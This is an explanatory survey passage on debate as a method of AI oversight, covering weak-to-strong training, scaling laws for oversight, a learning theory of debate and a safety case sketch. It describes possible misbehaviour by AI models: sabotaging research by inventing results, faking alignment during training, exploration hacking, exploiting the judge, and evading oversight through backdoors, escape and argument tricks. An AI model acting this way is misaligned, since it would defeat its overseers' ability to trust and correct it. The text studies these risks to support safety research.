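The training runs of 2026 used mathematics problems with known answers, but developers would need debate mainly for questions without them. Whether the gains would carry over depends on what kind of new question a developer has in mind:

- Unseen questions are new to the model but no more difficult than the ones it trained on.
- Questions beyond the judge are ones that the judge could not answer without help.
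- Questions beyond the key are harder than any on which somebody has compared the judge's verdicts with known answers.

A question can be too hard for the judge to solve but still have a known answer. A judge who can't solve an Olympiad problem may still give a verdict on a proposed solution, and the developer can check that verdict against the known answer. The developer can't do this for an open research problem, because its answer isn't known.

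| Study | Trained the debaters | Unseen questions | Beyond the judge | Beyond the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | Yes, because the judge could not read the story | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | No |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No | No | Partly, since one judge could solve few of its puzzles | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, mostly with the weakened judge | No |

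Kenton and colleagues divided their problems at random, so the test problems were no harder than the training problems. The small gap they found between the two sets is not evidence about whether debate training carries over to harder problems. Carro and colleagues' transfer test with human judges also used unseen questions on the same topic, and its result was inconclusive.

The last column shows no successes, partly because researchers need an answer key to score an experiment. They can simulate questions without known answers by not using the key until training is over, but none of these studies did so. For example, Google DeepMind's team used the answers to discover that the critic needed a word limit.

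### Training on a weaker model's labels

A related line of research asks how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor that knows less than it does. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment, weak-to-strong training, in 2023. A small model stands in for the human supervisor:

1. Researchers train the small model on questions with known answers.
2. The small model labels a second set of questions, making some mistakes.
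3. A larger model trains on those labels.
4. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trains on the true answers.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieves despite the flawed labels:

PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true answers − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels and 80% with true answers, the PGR is 50%.

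Burns and colleagues found that models in the GPT-4 family consistently did better than the models that had labelled their training data. A strong model may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels mainly show it which task to do, and it need not copy every mistake in them. Ordinary training still left the strong model well short of its full ability. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own answer when it disagreed with a label helped a lot on language tasks. According to *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between the two models was largest.

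Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added debate to the first two steps. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers then trained four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B to classify answers from the question and the transcript, using the true answers as labels. Each copy trained on transcripts from a different random run of the debates. The researchers averaged the four copies' predictions to label the second set of questions, then trained Qwen-14B on these labels.

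| Accuracy | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Everyday reasoning | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Strong model, ordinary weak labels | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Strong model, labels from consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| Strong model, labels from debate | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Strong model, true answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
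| PGR, ordinary labels | 44.1% | 51.3% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| PGR, labels from debate | 76.5% | 69.2% | 56.5% | 70.0% |

The increases in PGR look large because the gaps were small. On the science questions, a rise in PGR from 44.1% to 76.5% amounts to 1.1 more correct answers per hundred. The preference result means very little, because the two labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50%, and even the model trained on the true answers scored 50.8%. The PGR of 70% there means that the model closed 70% of a gap that ran from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

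On the other three tasks, debate scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than consultancy. This is some evidence that opposed arguments help a weak model produce better labels, and that a stronger model benefits from those labels. But Lang and colleagues divided the questions at random, and the weak model could already answer nearly nine in ten of them on three of the tasks. Their experiment therefore tested unseen questions that were mostly easy enough for the weak model to answer.

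It also avoided the main danger of debate training, which is that a model may search for answers that fool the labeller. The strong model could not do this because the labels were fixed before it trained on them.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version in which the weak model acted as the judge. The model read both sides' final explanations and used them to label science questions.

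Developers might try to improve weak labels by discarding doubtful ones. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), removing wrong labels can also worsen the mix of questions and leave the strong model less able to answer hard ones. Debate could have the same problem if developers kept only confident verdicts, since judges are probably most confident about easy questions.

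### What happens when the gap gets wider

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how well a weaker model could oversee a much stronger one. It uses chess-style ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning ten games for every one lost. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. They also rated the models as overseers and as opponents in four games, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the general ratings.

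"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate when the overseen model is 400 Elo points above its overseer in general capability. The estimates for the other games were 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for containing an AI in a simulated escape. Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge would do barely better than chance.

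The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the general ratings of the models tested ranged only from 1103 to 1377. Each debate dataset had just 20 questions. On one of the four datasets, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with general ability. Nobody trained the debaters or the judges to play these games, so training might shift the results in either direction.

An estimate near chance is consistent with Gemma 7B's poor results as a judge in 2024. Debate may help most when the knowledge gap between critic and judge is moderate, so that the critic knows more than the judge but the judge can still check what the critic points out.

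When a model is much more capable than its overseer, one option is to oversee in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an oversight game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. An overseer facing a model 800 points more capable would be 400 points behind and win about 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points each, every overseer would be 200 points ahead and win 76% of the time, so all four would succeed about 33% of the time.

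The staged approach helps a lot in this example but still fails two times in three. It also assumes that a successful game makes the next model trustworthy enough to oversee. Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if errors at different stages are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that they might not be.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could use programming or mathematics problems with reliable answers, sorted by how often the judge and the proposer solve them before training. The easy set would contain problems that the judge usually solves alone. The hard set would contain problems that the judge almost never solves and the proposer solves occasionally, perhaps in 10% to 40% of attempts. The proposer has to solve some of them because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reinforce.

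The researchers could freely use the answer key for the easy problems, but they would have to choose the word limits, the judge's instructions, the learning rate and the stopping rule using only those problems. Someone outside the team would hold the answer key for the hard problems until every run had finished. The researchers would keep a separate portion of the hard problems out of training and use it as the test.

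| Run | Reward on easy problems | Reward on hard problems | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, easy only | Debate | No training | Whether skills from easy problems carry over |
| Debate throughout | Debate | Debate | Whether verdicts remain a good reward beyond the key |
| No critic | Judge alone | Judge alone | What the critic adds |
| Key, easy only | Answer key | No training | How much correct rewards on easy problems help with hard ones |
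| Key throughout | Answer key | Answer key | The best result to expect from a perfect judge |

The first two runs distinguish between two ways debate training could help on harder questions. A model could carry over careful habits it learned on easy problems, even if the judge were useless on hard ones. Or those habits might not carry over, but the judge's verdicts could stay accurate enough for the model to keep learning on the hard problems themselves. A developer would want to know which to rely on.

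All runs should start from the same model and use the same learning rate and number of solutions, to avoid the doubt about slower learning in the Google DeepMind comparison. Each run should also be repeated with several random seeds.

The main result would be accuracy on the hard test problems at the step where the stopping rule ended training, not peak accuracy. The researchers should also record the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted over time, which would reveal judge exploitation on the hard problems even if there had been no sign of it on the easy ones.

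The experiment would need roughly 1,400 test problems per run to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 35%, or fewer if the analysis compares the runs problem by problem. Using several levels of difficulty instead of two could also show whether debate's benefit shrinks gradually or disappears suddenly.

### A theory of learning from verdicts

The 2018 complexity results describe debaters who already know how to play perfectly. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters could learn the right answers from verdicts. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned about the world than from raw computation, so a theory of oversight should centre on learning.

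In this model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives an answer, then exchanges a fixed number of arguments with the critic. The debaters then see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. For each judge in the set, perfect play leads to a single answer to each question, and for the real judge that answer is true.

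A mistake here is a wrong answer by the proposer, regardless of the verdict. Debaters are said to be able to learn if their total number of mistakes stays below some fixed limit, no matter how many questions they are asked.

The main result identifies that limit for debaters who cooperate and make no random choices. Imagine an examiner who tries to cause mistakes by choosing the questions and the verdicts. The examiner's only restriction is that the verdicts must fit at least one judge in the set. For a set of judges V, the debate learning dimension is

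DLdim(V) = sup_T min_q max_h m(h, q).

Here T is the examiner's complete plan, covering everything the debaters might do, and q is one possible run under that plan. The term h is a possible set of true answers that fits all the verdicts, and m(h, q) is the number of mistakes in the run if h is right. The examiner chooses the plan that leads to the most mistakes, the debaters choose the run that leads to the fewest, and h is then whichever set gives the most mistakes while fitting the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the resulting number of mistakes is finite, and that this number is the best achievable limit on mistakes.

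The theory has no separate test set. The limit holds even if questions become harder at any time, because the judge keeps giving verdicts on every question. The theorem guarantees nothing about harder questions once the verdicts stop.

A limit on the learner's total mistakes also limits its expected error rate on unseen questions from the same source. Suppose the limit is ten mistakes and 1,000 questions arrive at random from one source. By a standard argument in learning theory, a version of the learner picked at random from that run would, on average, be wrong about at most 1% of further questions from that source. The argument doesn't extend to questions from a harder source.

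Opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones in this model. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly and the proposer has two possible arguments. One forces the judge to the right answer. With the other, weaker argument, the critic's reply decides the verdict. If the critic always objects, the proposer finds the right answer after 1.5 losses on average. If the critic agrees instead, the proposer never finds the right answer in the quarter of runs where it starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument.

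A critic that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because it would lose every debate against a perfect proposer. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the debates that the critic could have won. They construct a case in which, even with this change, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

These examples are a weak argument against using opponents in practice. Reinforcement learning raises average reward, not worst-case reward, and the trained critics of 2026 had learned to object to nearly everything. Cooperation also depends on both debaters trying to find the truth, and a developer who needs to oversee them can't assume that they are.

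Wrong verdicts from judges can cause more mistakes in learning from debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In online learning, the number of mistakes need not exceed the number of wrong labels by much. In learning from debate, it can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the debate learning dimension. With a dimension of 10 and 50 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, the general guarantee for cooperating debaters allows up to 8,000 mistakes on average. A low rate of wrong verdicts therefore doesn't ensure a low rate of wrong answers, though real judges may lead to far fewer mistakes than the worst case.

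### A safety case that keeps training

Buhl and colleagues deal with harder questions by never ending the training. Their 2025 paper sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

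The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during deployment, because training continues.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim needs evidence that a realistic model can play well and that training has produced such play. For the second, the researchers imagine a process that expands every argument and counterargument and asks human judges about each final point. This process would be far too large to run, but they hope to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers. They would then have to show that the process itself usually gives true answers, even after small changes to its inputs.

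The third claim is needed because a model that was honest in training might behave differently afterwards, either because it faces unfamiliar questions or because it only pretended to share its developers' aims during training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore hold a debate about every answer and action in deployment and regularly update the model using the verdicts.

Updates correct a problem only after it has occurred, so the fourth claim requires a setting where a few bad actions do little damage. Suppose a 12-hour run contains 2,000 actions, of which at most 0.5%, or ten, are wrong. The argument works if serious sabotage would take many more than ten. The researchers assume that each error is as harmful as possible, since they cannot predict where the judge will fail. They would also put the final paper through several more debates and use it only if it passed all of them.

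"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" doubts that anyone could currently make a strong safety argument of the kind it outlines. It cannot yet rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good strategies during training, and it leaves the evidence for stability blank. It also describes a trick that its preferred protocol, prover-estimator debate, might miss. A debater could use one term in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true by itself although the argument is invalid. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but the protocol doesn't include cross-examination.

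The required error rate is another problem. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so errors caused by lack of ability also count against it. Google DeepMind's best debate-trained proposer answered about a quarter of the test problems incorrectly. That experiment had a different purpose, but it indicates how far current results are from the second claim.

The judge is probably the weakest point when debate is applied to harder questions. With continued training, a developer needn't assume that the model's honesty will carry over to new questions, but must assume that the judge's accuracy will. The researchers suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and admit that the results may not generalise to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. If the judge makes systematic errors in those subjects, each update during deployment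 would train the model towards wrong answers, and the debates meant to detect the problem would be subject to the same errors.
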